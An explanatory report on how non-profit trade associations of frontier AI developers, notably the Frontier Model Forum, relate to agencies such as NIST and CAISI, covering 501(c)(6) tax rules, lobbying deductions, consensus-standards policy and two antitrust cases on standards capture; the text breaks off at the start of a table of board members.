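# Non-profit associations between frontier AI developers and government agencies: roles, funding and conflicts of interest

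## What a 501(c)(6) association is and how it can influence an agency

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. In the United States, these companies work with the federal government both directly and through non-profit associations that they fund and help govern. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which several developers founded in 2023. These associations act as intermediaries, carrying information, proposals or money between companies and public agencies. They may write safety practices, circulate threat information, fund research, run benchmarks, comment on draft government standards or lobby Congress. The agencies they are most likely to work with are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency for measurement and technical standards, and the Center for AI Standards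 and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models.

Agencies have a practical reason to welcome these associations: the companies that build frontier models have much of the knowledge about how the models behave, and an association can gather it from several competitors at once. The concern is that an agency or customer may later judge a firm against a safety practice that the firm helped write. How serious this concern is depends largely on tax law and the law on technical standards.

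### A league for a whole line of business

Many of these associations are organized under section 501(c)(6) of the Internal Revenue Code, which exempts "business leagues" from federal income tax, along with chambers of commerce, real estate boards, boards of trade and, since 1966, professional football leagues. The statute itself requires only that the organization not exist for profit and that none of its net earnings go to a private shareholder or individual.

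The Treasury regulation *Business leagues, chambers of commerce, real estate boards, and boards of trade* describes a business league as an association of persons with a common business interest, which exists to promote that interest and does not carry on a business ordinarily run for profit. Its activities should improve conditions in "one or more lines of business" rather than provide particular services for individual persons. A cooperative that earns just enough to support itself still fails to qualify if it runs an ordinary business. In 1927 the Board of Tax Appeals refused the exemption to a corporation that associations of insurance companies had set up to do printing for their members. An AI association that sold model evaluations to individual members at cost could be refused the exemption for the same reason.

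The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, applies these rules. The IRS's *Exemption requirements* add that a league must receive "meaningful membership support" and show that its work will advance the conditions of a trade or the interests of the community. A league can therefore meet the second requirement by improving conditions only for its own industry.

The Supreme Court examined the phrase "line of business" in *National Muffler Dealers Association v. United States* (1979). In 1971, during a fight for control of the Midas muffler company, dealers who held Midas franchises formed an association to bargain with its management. Midas agreed to a new contract that let it end a franchise during its 20-year term only for cause, and it dropped a service charge on customers replacing a guaranteed muffler. The association then applied for tax exemption as a business league.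 When the IRS objected that the association did not represent the industry, it removed the bylaw requiring members to be Midas dealers. But it never recruited a dealer from outside Midas, and three years later its president was still addressing prospective members as "Dear Fellow Midas Dealer".

The association lost by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Blackmun traced the exemption to 1913, when the United States Chamber of Commerce asked the Senate to exempt non-profit business groups from the new income tax. The Chamber argued that members paid dues for benefits they would share with everyone else in their community or industry. The Senate committee rejected the Chamber's broad wording, which would have covered every non-profit commercial organisation, and listed business leagues alongside chambers of commerce and boards of trade. Treasury later interpreted the vague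 term "business league" by comparison with the other organisations listed. Over the following half-century, officials and courts took a line of business to mean an entire industry, or all parts of an industry within one area, and the IRS still uses that definition. Midas had about 21% of the replacement muffler business in 18 large metropolitan markets, and its dealers' gains would come at the expense of other muffler dealers. Blackmun wrote that businesses could not use the exemption to gain an advantage over competitors in their own industry.

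Justice Stewart's dissent noted that Treasury's first definition, from 1919, did not require a league's work to resemble that of a chamber of commerce. The majority replied that an agency may change its interpretation with experience, and that courts should defer to a reasonable one. That reply has carried less weight since 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine that required judges to defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service survey (Chung, 2025), reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since declined to follow a Treasury interpretation of the neighbouring section 501(c)(4). The line-of-business regulation was still in force in August 2026.

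For an association of a few frontier AI developers, the difficulty is how narrowly to define the line of business. An association of the largest AI firms looks like a segment if the line of business is AI development, but it may come close to the whole field if the line of business is developing frontier models. *National Muffler* establishes that one brand is too narrow, but gives little help with a case like this. Formally open membership would not resolve the question either. An IRS audit guide tells examiners to check the actual list of members, since a league that is open to all on paper may in practice contain only part of an industry.

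Even a strict reading of the test protects only rival firms, by guarding against a tax subsidy for their competitors. It does not protect customers or the public when an entire industry acts in its own interest.

### Dues, lobbying and disclosure

Companies can also fund two other common kinds of non-profit. A 501(c)(3) charity has a charitable, educational or scientific purpose. A 501(c)(4) organisation promotes social welfare, which in practice often means advocacy. The table follows Chung's account of the rules.

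| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | 501(c)(6) association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to it | Gifts are deductible | Gifts generally are not; a business may be able to deduct dues, minus the share for lobbying | A business may be able to deduct dues, minus the share for lobbying |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the exempt purpose | Unlimited, if it serves the exempt purpose |
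| Election campaigns | None | Allowed, but not as the primary activity | Allowed, but not as the primary activity |
| Annual return (Form 990) | Public | Public | Public |
| Names of large donors | Go to the IRS; public only for private foundations | Stay in the organisation's own records | Stay in the organisation's own records |

The rule in the bottom row limits what outsiders can learn about an association's funding. Form 990 has a schedule for large contributions, generally those of $5,000 or more. A 501(c)(6) association lists the amounts there but not the contributors' names, which it must keep on file in case the IRS asks for them. A reader of the return can therefore see that someone gave $2 million, but not who. The IRS first tried to stop collecting the names in 2018. A federal court in Montana threw out that change because the IRS had skipped the required public comment, and the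 IRS made the same change properly in 2020. Chung argues that Congress could probably require more disclosure. The Supreme Court struck down a California donor-disclosure rule in 2021, but that rule was a condition for operating in the state at all, whereas a federal rule would be a condition for an optional tax benefit.

To illustrate the rules on lobbying, suppose an association has ten member companies that each pay $500,000 a year in dues, and it spends 20% of the resulting $5 million on lobbying.

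Each company can deduct its dues as a business expense, except for the $100,000 that pays for lobbying. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, deducting the other $400,000 saves a profitable company $84,000. Being unable to deduct the lobbying part costs it $21,000 in additional tax.

The association can either notify its members about its lobbying or pay a tax itself. Section 6033(e) of the Code requires the notice, which tells members, when they are billed, what share of their dues the association reasonably expects to spend on lobbying, as the IRS explains in its guidance on dues. If the association sends the notices, it reports $5 million in dues, $1 million in lobbying costs and $1 million of dues that the notices covered, and owes no tax on the lobbying money. If it sends no notice, each member deducts its whole $500,000, and the association pays a proxy tax on the lobbying money in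 place of the tax the members did not pay, as the IRS's *Proxy tax* page describes. The Code sets the proxy tax at the top corporate rate, so the association would owe $210,000, or $21,000 for each member. If every member is profitable, the Treasury collects the same amount either way. Members with losses have reason to prefer the notice, because an extra deduction is worth little to them that year.

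An association can also underestimate its lobbying share. If its notices had put the share at 15%, they would have covered $750,000, and the association would owe $52,500 in proxy tax on the other $250,000. The IRS may waive the tax if the estimate was reasonable and the association adds the shortfall to its estimate for the next year.

Compare a charity that also spends $5 million a year. Charities can choose to have the IRS judge their lobbying by a sliding scale, which starts at 20% of the first $500,000 of spending and falls to 5% of everything above $1.5 million. For this charity the scale gives $400,000. Above that it pays a 25% excise tax, and if it normally spends more than one and a half times the limit it loses its exemption. The trade association's $1 million would be far over the line. (Few charities opt for the scale. The rest must keep lobbying from being a "substantial part"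 of their activities, a test with no fixed number.)

The definition of lobbying matters more here than any of these rates. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) require an association to report what it spends on influencing legislation, on campaigning, and on direct contact with a "covered executive branch official" to sway that official's actions. The covered officials are the President and Vice-President, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, and cabinet-level officials and their immediate deputies. Scientists at NIST and programme managers at CAISI are not covered. Unless it aimed to influence legislation, an association could spend its whole budget on meetings with them about a draft standard without any of it counting as lobbying, and its members could deduct all their dues.

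Associations also have some latitude in how they calculate their lobbying costs. One permitted method multiplies total operating costs by the share of staff hours spent on lobbying. In an example in the IRS instructions, an association with $300,000 in operating costs and 3,000 of 6,000 staff hours spent on lobbying has lobbying costs of $150,000. The association may count a person's lobbying time as zero if it is less than 5% of their total time and they have no direct contact with legislators or covered officials. The lobbying figure on a tax return is therefore a fair guide to an association's work on Congress but not to its influence on a technical agency.

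### How a private document becomes public policy

American agencies often do not write their own technical requirements. In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress put an existing White House policy into law and directed agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies write through an open and balanced process, instead of standards the government writes for itself. Agencies can make exceptions where such a standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and regulate, sets the working rules in Circular A-119. When it revised the circular, OMB (2016) said the policy was meant to save the government the cost of writing standards, encourage trade and competition, and draw on private expertise.

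When a private body starts work on a standard, such as a method for testing a product, an agency with an interest in the subject should send staff, who may debate, vote and even chair the committee. If the body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, the agency should not draft a competing one. When the agency later needs a requirement, it first looks for an existing standard, and if it uses a government standard in place of a consensus one, it must file its reasons with OMB through NIST. It can put the private standard into a purchasing contract, a guidance document or a regulation, in whole or by reference. If it puts the standard into a regulation, the private committee's text binds everyone the regulation covers.

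Congress and OMB can tolerate this because of the process the private body is supposed to follow. The circular names five attributes of that process. Openness means that interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, under transparent procedures. Balance means that many kinds of participants are meaningfully involved and none controls the outcome. Due process covers published procedures, adequate notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and a fair way to resolve conflicts. The body must also have an impartial appeals process. Finally, its decisions must rest on consensus, which means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after it has considered objections fairly.

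These protections are real but weaker in places than their wording suggests. The appeals attribute covers only *procedural* appeals. A consumer group can appeal if it had no notice of a meeting, but if it thinks the standard is too weak, it has to win that argument in committee. OMB also softened its draft after standards bodies and others complained of the burden. It removed a phrase that would have guaranteed a chance to participate "at all stages" and narrowed a right of "full access" to other participants' views. However, it strengthened the balance attribute by adding the language about domination by a single interest.

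A best-practice paper written only by an association's member companies is not a voluntary consensus standard, so the statutory preference for such standards does not apply to it. Suppose staff from six AI companies, meeting through their association, write a document on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot join the drafting, and a single interest makes all the decisions. Nobody has to publish objections, there is no appeal, and only the six companies have to agree. The paper may still be very good, since the companies know the systems, and they can finish in months what an open committee might argue over for years.

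An association's paper can still influence policy. Most simply, the association can submit it to an agency as a comment on a draft, and the agency may find it persuasive. A standards body can also adopt the paper. The circular counts standards that such bodies "adopted" as well as those they developed, provided the adoption went through the full process. Adoption by a standards body is probably the best route, because outsiders have a say before the document gains any official standing.

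An agency may also use a suitable standard from another source if no suitable consensus standard exists. If one exists but would be impractical, OMB tells agencies to consider other standards that meet their needs, deliver good technical and economic outcomes and are "widely utilized in the marketplace". Commenters had asked for this flexibility because standards for emerging technologies may not come out of the traditional process. In a market with a handful of large developers, those developers can meet the wide-use condition by following their own paper.

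Under the circular, before using any standard, an agency should weigh how much it protects public health and safety, whether small firms can comply, how closely the body that wrote it kept to the five attributes, and whether fees or other barriers kept out small firms, public interest groups or the general public. Definitions, units and test methods that are mainly empirical ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective factors. The circular leaves the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable. An industry paper on how to measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is mostly empirical. A paper on how much of that help is tolerable is about acceptable risk, and an agency that accepted it from an association as readily as the measurement paper would be giving away a decision that belongs to the agency. To tell the two apart, the agency needs staff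 who understand the subject and did not learn it all from the association.

### Four sources of conflict

A conflict of interest exists when people who make a judgement for others stand to gain or lose by it. It is a reason to examine the arrangements around the judgement, but it does not show that the judgement was biased. An engineer with shares in an AI company may write an excellent safety test. In associations of this kind, four arrangements need separate attention, because a safeguard against one can fail to address the others.

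An association funded by dues from the companies whose conduct it writes about can lose that income if it displeases them. The risk depends on how much of the money comes from the largest members, how easily they can withdraw it, and whether the association has other sources of income. A 501(c)(6) association will always depend on its members to some extent, because it needs meaningful support from them to qualify for its tax exemption. None of the five attributes in OMB Circular A-119 concerns funding. OMB treats fees as a possible barrier to participation, which is a separate problem from financial dependence on members. Agencies may also support standards bodies with public money through grants, contracts and memberships.

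Funding does not necessarily determine who governs an association. Companies may fund a body whose board they can neither appoint nor remove, and a body that charges nothing may still reserve its board seats for companies. Control depends on who elects the directors, who approves a document before publication, and whether one member can block it. The conditions for exemption do not require any directors from outside the membership. The balance requirement limits the power of any one interest only in the development of a consensus standard, so it does not apply when an association publishes its own papers.

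Funding free of conflicts of interest and a fair vote among participants do not help people who never take part. In AI, these might be smaller developers, companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download, businesses that build on other firms' models, independent researchers, or the people a failure would hurt. The line-of-business test gives some protection to competitors within the industry and none to the others. Circular A-119 covers them better in principle, but a right to join a committee is of little use to a group that cannot pay someone to sit on it for two years.

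The last source of influence is the movement of people between the association, its members and government. Someone may draft a practice at a company, defend it at the association and then judge it at an agency, or move in the opposite direction. That person brings expertise the agency badly needs, along with old loyalties and perhaps the hope of a future job. A person can also hold roles at the agency and the association at the same time. Federal law generally bars federal employees from official work that affects an outside organisation on whose board they serve. In 1998 the Justice Department concluded that this bar does not prevent them from serving on the boards of standards bodies, where the board plays an integral part in setting standards, because Congress had told agencies to take an active role in those bodies. OMB repeats that opinion and adds that agency representatives should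 avoid "the practice or the appearance of undue influence" on a standards body. It gives no similar warning about the influence that the body and its members may have on the official.

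## Two court cases in which companies misused a standards body

Outsiders can usually only suspect that a company has manipulated a safety standard for its own benefit, but juries saw the evidence in two lawsuits, one about boilers and the other about electrical wiring. In the boiler case, the company settled and the jury found against the standards body, while in the wiring case the jury found against the company. Both cases reached the Supreme Court. Each involved a private non-profit whose safety code most state governments had made law. Both plaintiffs sued under antitrust law, which lets an injured business collect three times its losses.

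### A letter about boilers

When the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* in 1982, the society (ASME) had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes and standards. Volunteers from industry and government did much of the society's work. Forty-six states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code.

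A heating boiler can explode if its water falls too low, so that code requires a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel when the water drops to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades with a float that sank with the water and tripped a switch. In the mid-1960s a company called Hydrolevel began selling a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, and it could dip below the probe for a moment while the overall level was still safe, so Hydrolevel built in a short delay.

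In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met T. R. Hardin, the subcommittee's chairman and an executive at a boiler insurance company. The conglomerate ITT controlled the insurer and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. The group decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and James and Hardin helped word the question to get a negative answer.

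The letter went out under the name of another McDonnell & Miller vice-president. An ASME employee followed the usual routine and passed it to Hardin. ASME's procedures let a subcommittee chairman reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as "unofficial", so Hardin answered a question he had helped to write. The employee signed the answer without checking it and mailed it on ASME stationery.

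Hardin wrote that a cutoff must act "immediately and positively" when the water reached the bottom of the gauge, and that a time delay left "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous point. His conclusion did not follow because, as the appeals court pointed out, a cutoff with a time delay would still stop the fuel in time if it was mounted high enough. McDonnell & Miller nevertheless instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the ASME code.

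Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME's boiler committee told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, another ASME committee investigated, missed James's part in the original inquiry and concluded that all ASME officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, and before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for their salvage value.

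James's position at ASME was valuable to his employer. In a 1973 memo recommending that the company keep him, a McDonnell & Miller executive praised his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it for the company's market share of more than 70%.

### Why the society itself was liable

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000, which left ASME as the only defendant at trial. The judge told the jury that ASME was liable only if it had ratified its agents' actions or the agents had acted in its interests. The jury found against ASME anyway, and the court entered a judgment of about $7.5 million. The appeals court considered the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation, but it upheld ASME's liability on the broader ground of apparent authority.

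An agent has apparent authority when an organisation's own conduct leads outsiders to believe that the agent speaks for it. Courts already applied this rule to fraud. In 1929, the Supreme Court held a railroad liable when an employee forged a bill of lading to enrich himself. A customer who read the boiler letter saw ASME's stationery and an ASME official's signature, and relied on ASME's reputation for expertise on boilers. It made no difference to that customer, or to Hydrolevel, whether Hardin had meant to help ASME or a manufacturer.

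The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three, though the Chief Justice agreed only with the result. Justice Blackmun argued that the society was best placed to prevent such abuse because only it could change how it supervised its volunteers. If it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what they did. He added that its non-profit status did not excuse it, since its codes brought it fees, prestige and influence.

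In dissent, Justice Powell noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to a judgment more than nine times what the companies behind the fraud had paid to settle. He thought an association had no adequate way to protect itself, and that ASME might stop answering questions. Blackmun replied that ASME had already found a way to protect itself. After the Hydrolevel affair, it began publishing all written technical inquiries about its codes, along with its interpretations, and a review before publication had found some that needed correcting. Blackmun's argument is stronger, because Hardin's letter harmed Hydrolevel while the company didn't know about it and nobody else was checking it. Powell's complaint about who paid is harder to answer, and Congress later gave standards bodies some relief.

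The majority did not decide what would happen if someone challenged a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety.

### A packed meeting

The second case involved an open vote. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. In the 1980s it had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, insurers, firefighters, academics and government officials. The Second Circuit's appeals ruling, *Indian Head v. Allied Tube & Conduit* (1987), includes a 1982 survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Twenty-six had adopted the code unchanged, and another 19 had adopted it after amending an average of 12 of its 114 articles. Private testing laboratories, insurers and electrical inspectors also relied on the code, so a product outside the code was hard to sell even where it was legal.

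The code permitted builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, called conduit. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made conduit from polyvinyl chloride, a plastic, and said it was more flexible than steel, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. However, the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire, and neither side at trial disputed that this concern had an objective basis.

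In 1978 Carlon asked the NFPA to include plastic conduit in the 1981 code. An expert panel rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after further fact-finding and field demonstrations. Under NFPA rules, no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats on a panel. But the proposal still had to pass the annual meeting in May 1980, where it needed a simple majority of the members present.

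Allied Tube, the largest U.S. producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) and vote against plastic conduit, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). The companies planned this partly at meetings of a section of their trade association, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association. Allied alone brought 155 people, including sales agents, staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a national sales director. The steel companies spent over $100,000 on memberships, registration and attendance. At the NFPA meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. Few recruits had the technical papers they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke.

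The meeting sent the proposal back to the panel by 394 votes to 390, which kept plastic conduit out of the 1981 code. If all 230 recruits voted with the majority, the other members voted 390 to 164 against sending it back.

Only people who had been NFPA members for at least 30 days could vote, and this safeguard made it harder for Carlon to respond. Carlon had sought support from the plastics industry, fire marshals and others, but it did not learn until about April 18 that members could move from the floor to send the proposal back, and by then it was too late to sign up more voters. Carlon appealed, but the NFPA's board denied the appeal, finding that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them. Carlon also asked for an interim amendment to the code, but the NFPA refused because it did not consider the matter urgent enough. The NFPA approved plastic conduit for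 buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

The jury found that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It put Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after trebling. Carlon had dropped its claim against the NFPA before the trial, so the courts never decided whether the association was liable too.

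### Why the immunity for lobbying did not apply

The trial judge set the verdict aside because antitrust law generally does not apply to efforts to influence government. The rule comes from a 1961 case in which railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the railroads were immune even if they wanted to destroy the truckers as competitors. Allied argued that its case was similar because state and local governments relied heavily on the electrical code and lacked the expertise to second-guess it, so the best way to influence the law was to influence the NFPA.

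The Supreme Court accepted that Allied had genuinely tried to influence legislation, but rejected its claim of immunity by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote that the NFPA was not a legislature, even though governments frequently adopted its code. No government had given it official authority, and many of the people who voted at its meetings had money at stake and answered to no electorate. Packing the meeting might have been the most effective way to change the law, but that did not justify immunity, since in some situations the most effective way would be bribery. If every sincere attempt to influence government were immune, competitors could fix a price among themselves as long as they also proposed it to a regulator.

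The court ruled against Allied mainly because, by organising the vote, the company had become a decision-maker instead of just trying to persuade one. Allied could have argued its safety case before an unbiased standards body, or lobbied states and cities directly, and the lobbying would have been immune from antitrust liability. The NFPA's members also included makers, distributors and buyers of conduit, so a decision to leave a product out of the code was partly an agreement not to trade in it. Allied had followed the association's rules, but this was not a defence because those rules had failed to prevent the bias.

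Allied itself said that most of the harm to competition came from governments writing the code into law, but Carlon sought no compensation for that part. The $3.8 million in damages covered only the harm done in the market, independently of any law, by exclusion from the code and by Allied's use of that exclusion in its marketing. A company that captures a standard may therefore pay for only a small part of the advantage it gains.

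Justice White dissented. Companies could safely testify together before a legislature, and he asked why they should face a lawsuit for working together in a body whose text the legislature would copy. He argued that governments trusted such bodies because the members who voted understood the products, and most of them worked for companies that made or sold those products. He feared that a company with an honest concern about a rival's product would stay silent. Brennan answered that the ruling applied only to interested parties with decision-making power, and admitted that the case was "close to the line". White's worry remains, because manufacturers commonly vote on standards committees. Losing immunity does not make them liable, but they may have to defend their votes in court.

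### Congress reduces the damages

Neither ruling condemned competitors for writing standards together. In *Allied Tube*, the Court said that safety standards can have significant benefits for competition if they are based on objective expert judgement and written under procedures that prevent bias. Most lower courts therefore judged such standards under the "rule of reason", which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits.

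Standards bodies still wanted protection from lawsuits. At a 2003 House Judiciary Committee hearing on the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003*, NFPA president James Shannon testified that several antitrust suits had named the association. No court had found it liable, but defending the cases was costly. The committee's 2003 report on the bill describes another case. The Environmental Protection Agency had asked the standards body ASTM for more ways to assess old underground storage tanks. ASTM's new standard raised the number of approved methods from one to four, and opponents who had taken part in the process for six years sued. The parties settled in 2002.

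In June 2004 the bill became law as the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*. It covers bodies whose procedures have the five attributes in OMB Circular A-119, such as openness and balance. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. A body can notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its work, normally within 90 days of starting. If it does so and later loses a suit over that work, it owes only the plaintiff's actual losses. The Act also changes who pays legal fees in some cases. Notification does not imply government approval. The Act does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or unnecessary exchanges of commercial information.

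These rules would have mattered to ASME because the Act covers interpreting standards as well as drafting them. According to the House report, the *Hydrolevel* jury awarded $3.3 million before trebling. If ASME had qualified under the Act and given notice, it would not have faced triple that amount. A court might still have asked whether a reply that Hardin wrote alone came from an open and balanced process.

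Companies that take part in setting a standard get no such relief, so Allied would still face triple damages today. There is a good case for leaving them unprotected, since companies like Allied and McDonnell & Miller are the ones that gain from a biased standard, although the law firm Venable (2004) noted that the lack of protection had drawn significant criticism. A trade association that writes guidance without following the required procedures does not qualify for relief either.

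The Act's weak point is its finding that standards bodies "do not stand to benefit" from antitrust violations. A standards body may gain nothing from a particular fraud, but it does benefit from the wide use of its codes, as Blackmun had observed. The NFPA relies on selling and licensing its standards to pay for new ones, according to HPAC Engineering's *NFPA Backs 'Pro Codes Act' to Preserve Standards Copyright Protection* (2026). Standards bodies also helped shape the Act. One trade association that writes standards for air-conditioning equipment said it had worked with others on the law's "concept and language", according to ACHR News's *New Law Provides Anti-Trust Relief to Standards Developers* (2004). Blackmun wanted liability to give standards bodies an incentive to supervise their volunteers. Lower damages are easier on non-profits with little money, but they also weaken that incentive.

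### How well the safeguards worked

*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2011) argues that people with a stake in a standard can ethically help write it if the committee balances their interests and everyone discloses them and acts in good faith. The two cases suggest that balance and disclosure need to apply at every stage where someone can change the outcome.

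The NFPA limited each interest's share of the seats on its expert panel, and the panel approved plastic conduit. The limit did not apply at the annual meeting, where the steel companies won the vote. At ASME, a declaration that James worked for McDonnell & Miller would not have revealed the scheme, because the inquiry already came openly from that company. Hydrolevel needed to know that the subcommittee's two senior officers had helped write the inquiry. Hardin sent copies of his reply to the chairman and vice-chairman of the full boiler committee, but the Supreme Court found no sign that either had examined it carefully.

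Appeals did little to help either company. James took part in ASME's response to Hydrolevel's complaint. The NFPA's board rejected Carlon's appeal because nobody had broken a rule, but an appeals process that checks only whether people followed the rules cannot fix flaws in the rules themselves.

ASME began publishing its interpretations afterwards. The Second Circuit noted that the NFPA had amended its rules to prevent another vote like the one in 1980. Shannon told the House Judiciary Committee that by 2003 the NFPA balanced its technical committees so that no single group could dominate, and that anyone who disagreed with a decision could have a hearing before the association issued a code.

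There is less evidence on how often such measures prevent abuse. The findings in the 2004 Act list the principles of openness, balance and due process but cite no test of how well those principles work. Justice White thought abuses were no more than occasional, and the NFPA's record in court fits that view. But lawsuits are a poor way to count abuses that people hide. ASME investigated the boiler letter and cleared everyone involved. The truth came out four years after the letter, and only because a Senate subcommittee questioned James.

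The NFPA at least had members outside the industry to outvote, whereas the Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that develop AI.

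## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. The four companies compete for the same customers, and they created the FMF to work out together how to stop their most capable models from causing large-scale harm. The FMF hired an executive director, Chris Meserole, that October and a second employee the following March.

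The Frontier Model Forum gives itself three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on threats to public safety, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it mostly does not deal with disputes over copyright, bias or jobs. It also manages a fund for outside safety research. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to exchange information about threats.

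Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 20 May 2024. The FMF's *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, records no other company joining or leaving. In November 2026 the FMF's homepage named only the four founders, but Amazon endorsed a new FMF framework that same month, so the homepage is not a reliable list of members. Meta did not endorse the framework, but that alone does not show that it has left.

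### Who can join

For membership purposes, the FMF defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore trail the leader by several months and still qualify. The FMF says it chose a broad definition to bring in more participants. A developer that stops improving its models will no longer qualify once a better competing model has been in wide use for a year.

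Membership in the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) depends on more than capability. According to the FMF's *Membership* page, a member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in and help fund the FMF's activities for at least three years.

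These are reasonable conditions for a group that wants to improve safety practice, since a company that would never delay a release has little to contribute. But a capable developer that thinks claims of public danger are exaggerated cannot join without declaring the opposite, so any consensus among FMF members comes from companies that already accept those claims.

The conditions also do not require any particular level of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which assesses AI companies, concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but its criticism of oversight is hard to dismiss because the FMF asks applicants to have safety reviews and does not ask that anyone outside the company be able to overrule them.

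The admission rules also affect the FMF's tax status. It describes itself as a 501(c)(6) association, so the line-of-business test applies to it. An IRS examiner would want to know how many other companies meet the FMF's 12-month definition and whether it has turned any away. The six members do not include xAI, which develops the Grok models, or IBM, which launched a separate AI alliance with Meta before Meta joined the FMF. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that the FMF's founders were missing from that alliance and suggested that their ties to the FMF might be the reason. When companies split into rival associations, each association looks more like a segment of the industry, although Meta's move into the FMF weakened that division.

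The examiner would also ask who benefits from the work. Anyone can read the FMF's papers, including companies that pay nothing, which is the kind of shared benefit the Chamber of Commerce described to the Senate in 1913. The exchange of threat information serves members more directly. Unlike the members of the Midas dealers' association, FMF members sell competing products and have no common supplier to bargain with. However, a start-up that cannot build a frontier model or promise three years of funding cannot join, and its customers may still ask whether it follows the practices that the six members wrote.

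### Half a million dollars each

The FMF says its member firms fund it through fees. Its tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced by the data site Siviq, shows $2,000,000 in membership dues and $1,096 from all other sources. The FMF spent $1,026,420 that year, including about $288,000 on officers' pay, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. It made no grants from its own budget and finished the year with $974,676 in net assets, enough for another 11 months at the same rate of spending.

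The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Programmes took 55% of spending in 2024 and 61% in 2025, while administration fell from 42% to 35%. The remaining 3% and 4% went on "development", which on the tax return covers work such as setting up the application process for new members. The report does not give total spending, but if the FMF spent all of its 2025 revenue, programmes cost about $1.8 million, administration just over $1 million and development $120,000.

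The FMF does not publish what each member pays, but its finances are consistent with a flat annual fee of $500,000. Split equally among the six members, the 2025 revenue comes to $500,000 each. The $2 million on the earlier tax return comes to the same amount when split among the four founders, who were the only members for nearly all of that year. The FMF was also still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of that year. Unequal fees could add up to the same totals.

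For the companies, $500,000 is very little money. Microsoft reported revenue of about $282 billion for its 2025 financial year, or roughly $500,000 every minute. The FMF, however, would lose a sixth of its income if one member left. This imbalance gives each member some leverage, but the three-year commitment and the reserve reduce it, because no company can force the FMF to close by leaving over one paper it dislikes.

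The size of the FMF's budget may matter more than its source. On $3 million a year, the FMF cannot employ many people who can test a frontier model or check a member's account of its own safeguards. It has to rely on outside experts, most of whom work for the members. Even if a philanthropist replaced the members' dues, the FMF would still need the companies' engineers to tell it what is going on inside their models.

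### The board

Each voting member appoints one director, according to the tax return. The table gives the board as the annual report lists it.

| Member | Director | Listed title |
|---|---|---|
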